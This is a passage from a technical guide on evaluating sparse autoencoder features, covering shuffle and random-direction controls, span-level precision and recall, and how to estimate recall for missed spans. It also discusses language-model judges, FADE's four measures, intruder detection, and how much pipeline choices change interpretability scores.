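1. Shuffle the labels that mark texts as having or lacking the concept, then repeat the whole procedure, including the selection of features. If the top features still look good, the evaluation is reusing the texts. Shuffling also shows how high the best scores go by chance in the actual dictionary, with all its near-copies and rarely active features.

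2. Replace the SAE's features with random directions and compute both numbers for those. If the two still rise together, the agreement does not depend on what the SAE learned, and an overlap in their formulas is a likely cause. Hagmann and Riezler's method for detecting circular inputs suggests a further step, which is to fit a simple, readable model that predicts the second measure from the quantities in the ranking score. A nearly perfect fit means that the second measure adds nothing.

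3. Give the texts to a different judge, who has seen neither the feature's rank nor its activations and did not write the explanation. Include texts on which the feature is weakly active or silent.

4. Change the suspected confounder while keeping the concept, and the other way round. For the reasoning features, this means ordinary text with "wait" in it and reasoning without it.

A stricter form of the fourth test leaves an entire kind of alteration out of the selection. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects features by their responses to several kinds of prompt alteration, such as local edits and changes to the surrounding context. It then tests them on new examples of the same alterations, compares them with random features from the same pool, and finally tests them on a kind of alteration not used in the selection. On new examples, the selected features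 reproduced the expected difference between context changes and local edits in all 27 SAEs. That result rules out luck in the choice of examples, but only the test on the omitted kind can show whether the features respond to something more general than the alterations used to find them.

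## Precision and recall of activation spans

People can mark every month name in a text without looking at an SAE, so their marks can provide an independent check on a ranking of features. Precision and recall compare the marks with a feature's activations. Both depend on what researchers count, which they should decide before seeing any results.

### How to count spans

1. Choose an activation threshold. Because features differ in scale, it is often a fraction of the feature's maximum activation.

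2. Join neighbouring tokens above the threshold into activation spans, and decide whether a gap of a token or two ends a span.

3. Have someone who cannot see the activations mark the concept spans in the same text.

4. Fix a matching rule. The loosest rule accepts any overlap, even of one token. A stricter rule might require the shared tokens to make up at least half of all the tokens that the two spans cover together. Under one-to-one matching, each concept span can match only one activation span.

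5. Count the activation spans (A), the concept spans (C) and the one-to-one matches (M), and compute

precision = M / A

recall = M / C

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2M / (A + C)

Suppose a month feature from another dictionary has 200 activation spans in a corpus with 800 month names, and 160 of the spans match a month name one to one. Its precision is 160/200, or 0.80, and its recall is 160/800, or 0.20. F1 is 320/1,000, or 0.32. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower value than their ordinary average, 0.50.

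The rules for gaps and matches can change precision substantially. Bricken and colleagues (2023) examined a feature that responds to Arabic script. Their model's tokenizer often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the feature typically fires only on the last of them. A word of five such characters could therefore produce five activation spans inside one concept span. One-to-one matching would count one of them as correct and four as errors, for a precision of 0.2. If several activation spans may match the same concept span, all five are correct. If a gap of one token does not end a span, there is only one activation span, and it is correct under either rule.

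Features can also fire slightly early or late. Bricken and colleagues describe a DNA feature that may not fire on the first few letters of a sequence, but does fire on the punctuation in "5'-TCT" just before the sequence starts. This is reasonable for a feature that helps predict the next token, but a strict overlap rule could count it as an error.

### Tokens, spans and passages

Many studies count single tokens or whole passages instead of spans, and the three methods can give very different results. Suppose a feature fires on nine separate month names in one passage and on an unbroken run of 40 Roman numerals in another. Nine of its 49 active tokens are months, so its token precision is 0.18. Nine of its ten activation spans are months, so its span precision is 0.90. One of the two passages contains a month, so its passage precision is 0.50.

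Counting by passage also inflates the precision of features unrelated to the concept. If one token in a thousand is the name of a month, about 12% of 128-token passages contain at least one. A feature that fired once per passage at random would have a passage precision of about 0.12, compared with a token precision of 0.001. A precision figure means little without the share of all tokens, spans or passages that show the concept.

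Proteins provide the clearest example of recall changing with the unit counted. A protein language model processes amino acids much as a text model processes tokens, and biologists have already annotated many stretches of protein in the Swiss-Prot database. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on such a model and compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation. One feature fires on two particular positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a stretch hundreds of amino acids long. In the test data it fired nowhere else, so its precision was 1.0. Its recall was only 0.011 per amino acid, but 1.0 per domain because it fired somewhere in every one. F1 is about 0.02 with the first recall figure and 1.0 with the second.

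Simon and Zou measured precision per amino acid and recall per domain. This suits features that mark one part of a larger structure, but it makes high recall easy to achieve. A feature that fired at random on 1% of amino acids would fire at least once in 95% of domains that are 300 amino acids long. Its precision would equal the share of all amino acids that are annotated, so its F1 would exceed 0.5 for any annotation that covered more than about a third of amino acids.

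Simon and Zou required an F1 of 0.5 for a match. To guard against chance matches, they counted only pairs of features and annotations that passed on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins, and they repeated the analysis on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. The trained model had up to 2,548 matching features per layer. The shuffled model had none, although hundreds of its features responded to single types of amino acid. The generous recall measure therefore does not explain the trained model's matches.

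They also tried five thresholds for each feature, from 0 to 0.8 of its maximum activation, and kept the one with the highest F1. Choosing a threshold this way is harmless if the final score comes from other data. Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in Swiss-Prot, so the measured precision depends on the quality of the labels.

### What low precision and low recall mean

The month feature with a precision of 0.80 has 40 activation spans that are not months. The only way to find out what is wrong is to read them. If they are verbs, surnames and bits of computer code, the feature is mixed. If they are all days of the week, broadening the concept to "months and days of the week" would raise precision to 1.00. But if the corpus contains 1,200 days of the week, the broader concept has 2,000 spans, and recall falls to 200/2,000, or 0.10.

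Low recall usually means the feature covers only part of the concept. For example, the month feature might fire only on months in leases. If leases contain 200 of the corpus's 800 months and the feature's 160 correct spans are all among them, its recall for "months in leases" is 0.80, and its precision hasn't changed. Adjusting the description after seeing where a feature fires is another form of double dipping, so the researcher should compute the new precision and recall on text that wasn't used to adjust it.

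A feature can also have low recall because other features in the dictionary fire on some examples of the same concept. In a random sample, the Arabic feature of Bricken and colleagues failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", and another Arabic feature fired on exactly those five. Training can produce a less tidy version of this, called feature absorption. The sparsity penalty is lower if a general feature, such as one for mathematics, is inactive when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, is active. The general feature then has exceptions that its description does not mention.

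Low recall is a problem only for some uses. The claim that the top features in a ranking are pure depends on precision, and a feature that fires only on months in leases may be perfectly pure even though it misses months elsewhere. Recall matters when someone treats a feature not firing as evidence that the concept is absent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a feature for harmful requests. If it fires on all such requests, studying it can show how the model handles them in general, but if it fires on only some, the conclusions apply only to those.

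F1 does not show whether a feature has high precision or high recall. A feature with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.20 has the same F1 as one with a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.80, although the first is fairly pure and the second is mostly noise. F1 is convenient for choosing one feature out of thousands by a single number, for instance to steer a model's output, but it is a poor measure of purity.

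### Finding the spans that a feature missed

Precision takes less work to measure than recall, because it depends only on the spans where the feature fires. For the month feature, that means reading 200 spans. Measuring recall also requires finding the 640 mentions of months on which the feature did not fire, which could be anywhere in the rest of the corpus.

Suppose that the rest of the corpus consists of 1,000,000 short windows of text on which the feature is silent, and that 640 of them contain one missed month each. A researcher reads 1,000 of these windows at random. The chance of finding no month at all is

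(1 − 640/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.53

In more than half of such samples, the researcher finds no missed months and estimates recall at 160/160, or 1.00. One missed month in the sample represents 1,000 in the full corpus, which lowers the estimate to 160/1,160, or 0.14. No sample of this size can give an estimate close to the true value of 0.20. Finding no missed months in 1,000 windows is also compatible, at the usual 95% level, with as many as 3,000 in the full corpus, which would put recall at 0.05. To find about 50 missed months, the researcher would have to read 78,000 windows.

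A better method is to oversample windows that are likely to contain the concept and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a search for the names of months flags 5,000 of the silent windows, which include 600 of the 640 missed months. The researcher reads 500 flagged windows and 500 of the others. The flagged half of the sample should contain about 60 missed months. Each flagged window in the sample represents ten, so the estimate is 600 missed months and a recall of 160/760, or 0.21. The researcher reads the same 1,000 windows in total, and the estimate would usually fall between 0.18 and 0.26.

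The recall estimate is weakest for the unflagged text, which contains 40 missed months, perhaps misspelt or in another language. A sample of 500 windows has a 2% chance of including one. If it does, that window represents 1,990 others and the estimated recall falls to 0.06. The search should therefore flag too much rather than too little. It should also not be based on the feature's strongest examples. If these are all leases, a search for similar text will find more leases and miss the months in love letters. For a concept without a word list, such as sarcasm, a classifier that needs little compute can flag the text, as long as it does not use the SAE.

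Bricken and colleagues had the same difficulty with weights when they tested whether explanations could predict activations. They included many texts on which the feature fired, then reweighted the results to match the natural proportions. Their features typically fired on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so almost all the weight fell on random text where the feature did not fire. An explanation could then score well by predicting zero nearly everywhere, and even a small rate of false alarms lowered its score sharply. Precision and recall avoid part of this problem because they ignore text that has neither an activation nor the concept. But a single missed span in the random part of a sample can still outweigh everything else.

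Many researchers have not fully measured recall. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025), which studies features of whole sentences, concentrates on precision because recall needs labels that most text lacks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports having no rigorous way to measure recall at scale, since it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. It describes a basic check on a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, using the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. In every example, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. The result is impressive, but an encyclopedia's definition of the bridge is one of the easiest cases to test.

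Tian and colleagues have since generated the text automatically. For each feature, they collect 15 short passages that activate it, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and ask the language model GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They don't give the model an explanation of the feature, because an overly broad explanation would produce text that shouldn't activate the feature.

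They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. With only ten passages per feature, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, but 0.2 or less only about once in 600 times, so chance can hardly account for the 23.

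Poor generated text does not seem to account for the failures either. Human raters who did not know each text's source compared 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their feature with real examples that had activated it. They judged 79% of the generated passages indistinguishable from the examples, against 83% for genuine activating passages. Mean sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 in those with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million.

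These figures probably overstate the features' sensitivity. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. These rules excluded 51% of the features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the largest. High sensitivity is also easier to achieve than high recall for a named concept. If the month feature fires only in leases, its 15 examples are all leases, and so are the ten new passages. It could have a sensitivity of 1.00 and still miss three quarters of the months in the corpus. Low sensitivity is therefore strong evidence of a gap in the feature's coverage of the concept, but we can infer little from high sensitivity about how much of the concept it covers.

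### Strong activations and the full range

Precision also depends on which activations the researcher reads, because errors are rarest among the strongest. Suppose months make up all of the month feature's 50 strongest spans, 46 of the next 50, and 64 of the weakest 100. Raising the threshold to keep only the strongest spans then changes the scores as follows.

| Spans kept | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
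|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 strongest | 50 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 100 strongest | 96 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| All 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The top 20 examples, which judges often read, would all be months. This shows only that every activation above a certain threshold is on a month, and at that threshold the feature misses at least 94% of the months.

The Arabic feature has the same pattern. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens for the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 25% at the feature's weakest activations and 98% at activations above 5. They call this property specificity, but in medical statistics that term means the share of negative cases that a test correctly classifies as negative.

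Bricken and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activity and a rule for detecting Arabic script, which reflects both precision and recall. For two on-off variables that are both rare, the correlation is roughly √(precision × recall), so a precision of 0.81 would imply a recall of about 0.68. This estimate is rough because the reported correlation also depends on how strongly the feature activates. The correlations were 0.80 for the DNA feature, 0.55 for a Hebrew feature and 0.38 for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute the low base64 correlation mostly to their rule, which also accepted other strings of code that a different feature responded to.

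They knew that strong examples can mislead, since many neurons look monosemantic until one examines their weaker activations. They therefore divided each feature's range of activations into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from all of them. This is an improvement, but it still doesn't give the precision over all activations, because weak activations are usually far more common than strong ones. If 90% of a feature's activations fall in the lowest interval and half of those are wrong, while all the others are right, the average precision over the intervals is 0.95, but the precision over all activations is 0.55. To estimate the precision over all activations from such a sample, one has to weight each interval by the number of activations in it.

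Templeton and colleagues had the language model Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features of a much larger model. They had chosen these features because their meanings seemed straightforward. Claude rated the strong activations as highly consistent with the proposed meanings and the weak ones as less so. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues thought this mattered little, arguing that strong activations influence the model most and that setting weak ones to zero can remove many of the errors without making the reconstruction much worse.

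This is a fair argument for using a higher threshold, but the researcher then has to apply it to both precision and recall, rather than measuring precision on strong activations and recall on all of them. Errors also sometimes occur in activations that can't safely be discarded. Bricken and colleagues conceded that there might be some mixing of meanings in the weak activations of their features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues wrote in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that a large fraction of randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic.

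Choosing features by their strongest activations can reverse a comparison between methods. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested features on small image patches whose contents people had labelled. One of their measures is precision among the 16 patches that activate a feature most. Another, average precision, averages the precision at each correct patch in the whole ranking, so a feature scores well only if most patches with the concept rank near the top.

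They compared an SAE with k-means, a much older method that assigns each patch to one of a fixed number of clusters. On the top 16 patches, k-means had the higher precision, 0.795 against 0.748, so a ranking based on those patches would have put k-means first. But its mean average precision was 0.031, against 0.224 for the SAE. With 16,384 clusters, each one probably covered a small and uniform part of an object class, so the low score came mostly from poor recall.

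### Rules in place of human labels

A rule can label any amount of text, so both precision and recall take little effort to measure. Gao and colleagues generated rules automatically with a method called Neuron to Graph, which starts from up to 16 passages that activate a feature. It shortens each passage to the last few tokens that still activate the feature, then tests which of these tokens can be replaced by a filler. The result is a set of short token patterns with gaps. A rule for the month feature might consist of "in March", "in April" and so on.

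Gao and colleagues scored each rule as a prediction of the feature's activations. Their recall is the share of the feature's activations that match the rule, measured on up to 16 further activations. Their precision is the share of the rule's matches on which the feature is active. They mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" has good recall because it covers all these activations, but poor precision because the feature doesn't fire on most other uses of the word. The usual approach, as with the months, treats the rule as the concept and scores the feature against it, which swaps precision and recall.

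One example feature is active in passages with words such as "pranks", "Prankster" and "Puns". As a predictor of the feature's activations, its rule has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. The feature fires almost every time one of the rule's patterns occurs, but nearly half of its activations fall outside the patterns. If the feature is instead scored as a detector of the patterns, the two figures swap, giving a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.56. The figure of 0.56 is a rough estimate, since with 16 activations its standard error is about 0.12.

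The other example has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, and is active in passages full of digits, such as dates run together and user names. The rule failed, but the reason could lie in the feature or in the method. A person might describe the feature well as "digits inside a longer code", which a short list of token patterns cannot express. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rules capture only very simple patterns. High scores from such rules are therefore better evidence than low ones, except for features that are active on a large share of all tokens. A rule that matches nearly everything will score well on these features, because the calculation ignores how strongly a feature is active.

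Measured with the rules, TopK SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall, in Gao and colleagues' sense, and at least 0.9 times the precision of standard SAEs of the same size and similar sparsity. More of the TopK features' activations matched a simple pattern, which suggests that fewer were spurious.

### Recall for groups of features

If several features share a concept, as the Arabic features do, the recall of each one understates what the dictionary covers. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a measure for the whole group. For a concept c, they select every feature whose precision is at least τ, and then compute the share of cases with the concept in which at least one selected feature fires:

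D(c, τ) = all features j with P(c | feature j active) ≥ τ

Recall(c, τ) = P(at least one feature in D(c, τ) active | c)

Raising τ from 0.30 to 0.98 gives a curve that shows how much of the concept remains covered as the required precision rises.

Tan and colleagues applied this to decisions in a game instead of spans of text. A small model must put objects of four shapes into four buckets and work out from accepted and rejected moves which of two hidden rules applies. The eight concepts are the four shapes the model can pick and the four buckets it can choose. With a required precision of 0.8, average recall was 0.785 for the shapes and 1.000 for the buckets.

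The group was much less precise than its individual features. Its precision was 0.722 for the shapes and 0.513 for the buckets, where always answering "yes" would give an average of 0.25. This happens because features in a group tend to fire on the same correct cases but on different wrong ones. Suppose ten features all fire on the same 80 correct cases, and each also fires on 20 wrong cases of its own. Each feature has a precision of 0.8, but together they fire on 80 correct cases and 200 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.29. A group's recall should therefore be reported with the group's own precision, as Tan and colleagues do.

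Two other things may have raised the scores. Part of the SAE's training rewarded it for predicting the model's choice of action, which makes it less surprising that its features match the chosen buckets. The formula also sets no minimum number of activations, so a feature that fires on a single decision joins the group if that decision happens to show the concept. With thousands of features, these chance matches could cover much of a concept, unless the researchers select the group on some decisions and measure it on others.

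## Deciding whether a span shows the concept

Precision and recall are only as independent of a ranking as the labels used to compute them. Names of months are easy to label from a list of all twelve. No such list exists for sarcasm, so a person or a language model has to judge each span. If the judge and the ranking score rely on the same examples, or on the same idea of the concept, the check is partly circular.

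### Labels made for another purpose

Existing annotations are a good independent source of labels because the people who made them had usually never seen the SAE. With a labelled corpus, or a fixed rule applied to an unlabelled one, the researcher can get a yes or no for every token, span or passage with almost no effort.

But a rule can make the same mistakes as the feature. The month feature that also fires on the verbs "may" and "march" has a precision of 0.90, but a word list that ignores capital letters accepts all its spans and gives a precision of 1.00. A list that required capitals would catch nearly all of these errors, but would still accept the verb in "May I leave?"

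Human annotations have gaps as well. In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) trained a single dictionary on several image and text models at once and compared it with an earlier method, USAE. For each feature, they measured purity, the share of its activating images that carried the most common label. For the image encoder CLIP, purity averaged 0.80 on the top ten images and 0.53 on all active images, against 0.60 and 0.42 for USAE. They warn that the Open Images labels they used are incomplete and may not match what the features represent. They therefore don't take high purity as proof that a feature represents a concept perfectly, or low purity as proof of the opposite.

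Both errors are easy to illustrate. If annotators labelled only 70% of the cats, a feature that fires on every cat and nothing else has a purity of 0.70. Images in this collection can carry many labels, so a feature that fires on tennis matches, weddings and bus queues could have a purity of 1.00 for the label "person".

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues therefore use purity mainly to compare two methods under the same labels. This is reasonable if both methods' features respond to things that are labelled equally well. That may not be true of high- and low-ranked features. If the score favours features for common objects, and annotators label common objects more thoroughly, the top features will seem purer than the rest even if they aren't.

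### Predicting activations from an explanation

Most SAE features have no ready-made labels, so researchers often have a language model explain a feature from passages that activate it. A second model, or the same one in a new session, then uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active in other passages. In the original version, called simulation, the model predicts an activation for every token, and the explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

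Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, use yes-or-no questions instead. In detection, the judge reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those are the tokens that activate it. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with the open model Llama 70B costs $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation.

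Detection can estimate a feature's precision, measured as the share of its activating passages that show the concept. If the explanation names the concept, this is the share that the judge accepts. Paulo and colleagues test each explanation on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths. Each tenth contains the same number of activations, so weak activations get their proper weight without correction.

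Detection also uses 100 passages on which the feature does not activate, because a vague explanation can make any feature look pure. For example, nearly every passage fits "function words and punctuation", so a judge given that explanation would accept almost all the activating passages. It would also accept almost all the non-activating ones, which shows that the explanation is too vague.

Random silent passages are much worse at exposing an explanation that is only slightly too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, discussed this in a 2024 blog post using Gao and colleagues' example of a feature that fires on "stop" after words like "don't" and "won't". The post considers a broad explanation, "the word stop", and a narrow one, "stop after don't". If half the activations follow "won't", a judge given the narrow explanation rejects half of the activating passages, which exposes the fault.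 But suppose "stop" occurs in one silent passage in 500. A random sample of 100 silent passages then has only an 18% chance of containing the word, so the broad explanation gets a perfect score in most tests.

Detection can easily miss a feature's low recall. A feature for the word "stop" might miss most examples of it, but random passages where the feature is silent rarely contain the word, so detection would seldom reveal the misses. EleutherAI tried to find harder passages by taking those that activate features with similar decoder vectors. This is a good idea, but two similar features may fire on the same passage, and the method did not yet deal with that thoroughly. For a month feature, one could choose silent passages that contain days of the week, years or the verb "may".

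Fuzzing is closer to labelling spans, because the judge has to consider particular tokens. In the 2024 tests, EleutherAI took seven passages from each tenth of the activation range and marked the right tokens in five and random other tokens in two. The judge was very poor at recognising the wrongly marked passages. A judge that accepted every marking would be right 71% of the time, so accuracy has to be computed separately for right and wrong markings and averaged, as EleutherAI did.

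Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings of how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 passages. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. These correlations are high enough for the scores to separate good explanations from bad ones across a large set, but too low for them to establish whether a particular feature is pure.

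### The four measures in FADE

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, measure the fit between a feature and its explanation in four ways.

| Measure | Texts | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | New texts that a model writes from the explanation, and random natural texts | Absolute value of 2 × AUROC − 1, using the feature's activations |
| Responsiveness | Natural texts with strong and weak activations, which a judge rates for the concept | Same as for clarity |
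| Purity | Same as for responsiveness | Average precision |
| Faithfulness | Continuations that the model under study writes while the feature is strengthened, weakened or reversed | (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or 0 if this is negative |

For faithfulness, R is the largest share of continuations that show the concept at any setting, and R₀ is the share when the feature is set to zero. For responsiveness and purity, the judge rates the concept as absent, partly present or clearly present, and the partly present cases are dropped.

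One of the example features responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its explanation is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because natural passages that strongly activate the feature contain the word. Clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts produces texts that don't activate the feature. In this example, only clarity shows that the explanation is too broad.

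The measure called purity in *FADE* is not the share of activations that show the concept. It is average precision, which weights the precision at each activation threshold by the gain in recall there:

AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

Here pⱼ and rⱼ are the precision and recall at threshold j. The month feature with 200 activation spans has a precision of 0.80, but its average precision over these spans is about 0.94, because 36 of its 40 errors are among the weakest 100. If the sample also includes a million silent windows, including 640 where the feature missed a month, average precision drops to about 0.19 even though the feature is the same. A purity of this kind therefore means little unless the number of silent windows in the sample is also reported.

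Measured purity also depends on which model wrote the explanation. In one comparison, Puri and colleagues changed only this model, and mean purity ranged from 0.35 with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, to 0.73 with GPT-4o. A low value can therefore mean that the feature is mixed or that its explanation is bad. If a ranking favours features that are easy to describe, those features will probably also score higher on this measure, even if other features are equally pure.

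### Finding the odd passage out

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem by having the judge compare passages directly. The judge sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and one, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The activating tokens are highlighted in the four, and a similar number of random tokens are highlighted in the intruder. The judge has to pick out the intruder, and a random guess is right 20% of the time.

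The two researchers tested 56 features from four SAEs for SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and served as the human judges themselves. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

Language models agreed fairly well with people about which features were interpretable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human accuracy. On a smaller set of 40 features, with only three to five tests each, the two human judges had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with them.

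However, the accuracy is not an estimate of precision. Suppose the judge always recognises a passage that resembles none of the others, and guesses among them if there are several. A feature with a precision of 0.80, whose errors are all unrelated, would have an accuracy of about 0.67. A feature that fires half the time on Socrates and half the time on Los Angeles would have an accuracy of 0.75. When its four passages include two of each, the intruder is the only one without a partner, so the judge finds it. Features therefore score higher on the test if their activations fall into a few clear groups, even if the groups are unrelated.

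Sampling all four passages at a similar strength can hide even more. If the strong activations were all about Socrates and the weak ones all about Los Angeles, each test would contain only one subject, and the feature would get a perfect score. Paulo and Belrose checked for this with a second test, in which the intruder activates the same feature but at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak intruder among the strongest activations 51% of the time, so strong and weak activations often look different. When most of the passages were weak, the model did no better than chance. They conclude that most of the features can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off. Some of the difference could still be a matter of degree, as when a feature for anger fires weakly on irritation.

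Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the judge with a small model that turns each passage into a vector. They used the vectors to classify a new passage as more similar to activating passages or to silent ones. This method did little better than chance except on the strongest activations, and its scores correlated with human accuracy at only 0.48. They suspect that the vector reflects the passage as a whole and contains little information about the token that activates the feature.

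Intruder detection cannot supply the labels for precision or recall because it doesn't name a concept, but it is useful as a second check on an explanation. If a feature has high precision for its explanation but neither people nor models can find the intruder, the explanation is probably so vague that almost anything fits it.

### Text written to resemble the activating passages

A language model can also write texts that show the concept. Tian and colleagues do this to measure a feature's sensitivity, which is the share of newly written passages that activate it. In their early trials, adding an automatically written explanation to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature.

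The human raters who checked the new passages could tell relevant text from irrelevant text. They rated all 16 passages written for other features as weakly related or unrelated, and 96% of 24 genuine activating passages as closely related or indistinguishable. This supports their judgement that most of the new passages that failed to activate a feature were still good examples of its concept.

Sensitivity seems fairly independent of two likely confounders. Among 2,061 features of one large dictionary, its correlation was −0.06 with firing frequency and 0.06 with how closely a feature's decoder vector resembled its nearest neighbour. Its correlation with an automated interpretability score was 0.24. These correlations may differ in the full dictionary, because the other features in the sample of 10,000 did not pass the study's filters.

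The generated passages are less varied than natural ones. Of the pairs generated for the same feature, 28% shared a run of at least two tokens, compared with 18% of natural pairs. Ten generated passages therefore provide somewhat less information than ten independent ones. The generated passages also don't show where else the feature fires, so sensitivity cannot replace precision.

Generating texts without the concept is harder. EleutherAI notes that language models are not good at writing passages that almost contain a concept, which would test an explanation best. Puri and colleagues take their texts without the concept from a natural corpus, because telling a model to avoid a subject may bias what it writes.

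### Explanations written from the top activations

An explanation written from the same strong activations that set a feature's rank will tend to fit other strong activations too, so high precision on them does not independently support the ranking. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations written from the strongest activations with explanations written from passages sampled across the whole range. Those from the strongest activations were better at excluding passages where the feature is inactive, but they covered fewer of the activating passages, and their coverage fell faster as activations weakened. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test on strong activations alone would not have shown this. Explanations from the whole range were better on average, although some were too broad.

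It helps to write explanations from one set of data and test them on another. Puri and colleagues do this with separate parts of the Pile, a text collection. But new text doesn't remove a preference that the explainer has already learned. They examined explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by a model trained on explanations with high simulation scores. Among the 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores, clarity and responsiveness were only slightly better than in the whole sample, and purity was worse. They attribute the low purity of these explanations to the explainer's training.

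One could also write the explanation without activating passages. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a feature's decoder vector into a language model they trained to describe such vectors in words. For one SAE, the best version agreed with existing explanations on 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set. The method is only partly independent of top activations, because the model was trained on explanations that other models had written from top activations. Meng and colleagues also say that agreement with such explanations doesn't establish that the new ones are correct.

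Blind judging matters because a judge who knows that a feature ranks first may accept doubtful spans as examples of its concept. Mixing spans from high- and low-ranked features in random order helps hide the ranks. When Paulo and Belrose served as judges, they similarly mixed the features and hid how strongly each set of passages had activated its feature.

A second judge can reveal errors that only the first makes, but two language models may share errors. In the intruder tests, the four larger models correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.91 and with people at 0.77 to 0.84. The human figures were noisier because people did only 10 to 20 tests per feature, while the models did 100. That may explain part of the gap, but it would still be safer to have a person check some of the labels.

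### A small error rate on silent text

Even an excellent judge can ruin an estimate of recall. The month feature with a recall of 0.20 has 160 correct spans, and 640 missed months among a million silent windows. Suppose that a judge finds every missed month but wrongly reports a month in 0.1% of the other windows. This adds about 1,000 false misses:

160 / (160 + 640 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09

The same error rate hardly affects precision, because it produces less than one mistake among the 200 activation spans.

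Language-model judges may well be less accurate than this. Puri and colleagues compared several models with GPT-4o on nearly 290,000 ratings. GPT-4o mini agreed with 93.4% of GPT-4o's ratings of the concept as absent, 79.3% of its ratings as clearly present, and 44.8% of its ratings as partly present. GPT-4o isn't always right, and these texts are probably harder than random windows. But if GPT-4o mini wrongly reported a month in even 0.66% of silent windows, a tenth of its disagreement rate on absent concepts, estimated recall would fall to about 0.02.

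The problem remains when the judge reads a sample instead of the whole corpus. If the judge reads 500 of the windows that a word search did not flag, an error rate of 0.1% gives a 39% chance of at least one false report. A single false report would lower estimated recall from about 0.21 to 0.06, just as a real miss would. Whenever the judge reports the concept in one of these windows, a person should therefore check it.

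If the judge has read the full million windows, a person can check a random sample of its reports, of which there would be about 1,640, including 640 real ones. Checking 200 would usually give an estimate of between about 530 and 750 real misses, and recall between 0.18 and 0.23. This corrects for false reports but not for months that the judge overlooked, so the person should also read some of the windows that it rejected.

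### How much the pipeline changes the scores

Even with a good judge, a feature's score can change when the researcher repeats the procedure with slightly different choices. The most direct evidence comes from van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They computed simulation, detection, fuzzing and the *FADE* version of purity for features of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of activating passages, the model that wrote the explanation and its wording.

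For purity, the random draw accounted for 67% of the variance in scores on one model and 62% on the other. For simulation on Pythia-160M, it accounted for 59%, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. The largest share for the type of SAE on any measure was 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the choice of corpus accounted for 50%. Van der Ben and colleagues describe these shares as approximate because they did not test every combination of choices.

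For a ranking within one dictionary, the more relevant figure is the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score on every run, and an ICC near 0 means a feature's score on one run barely predicts its score on the next. In each cell below, the first value is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

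| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
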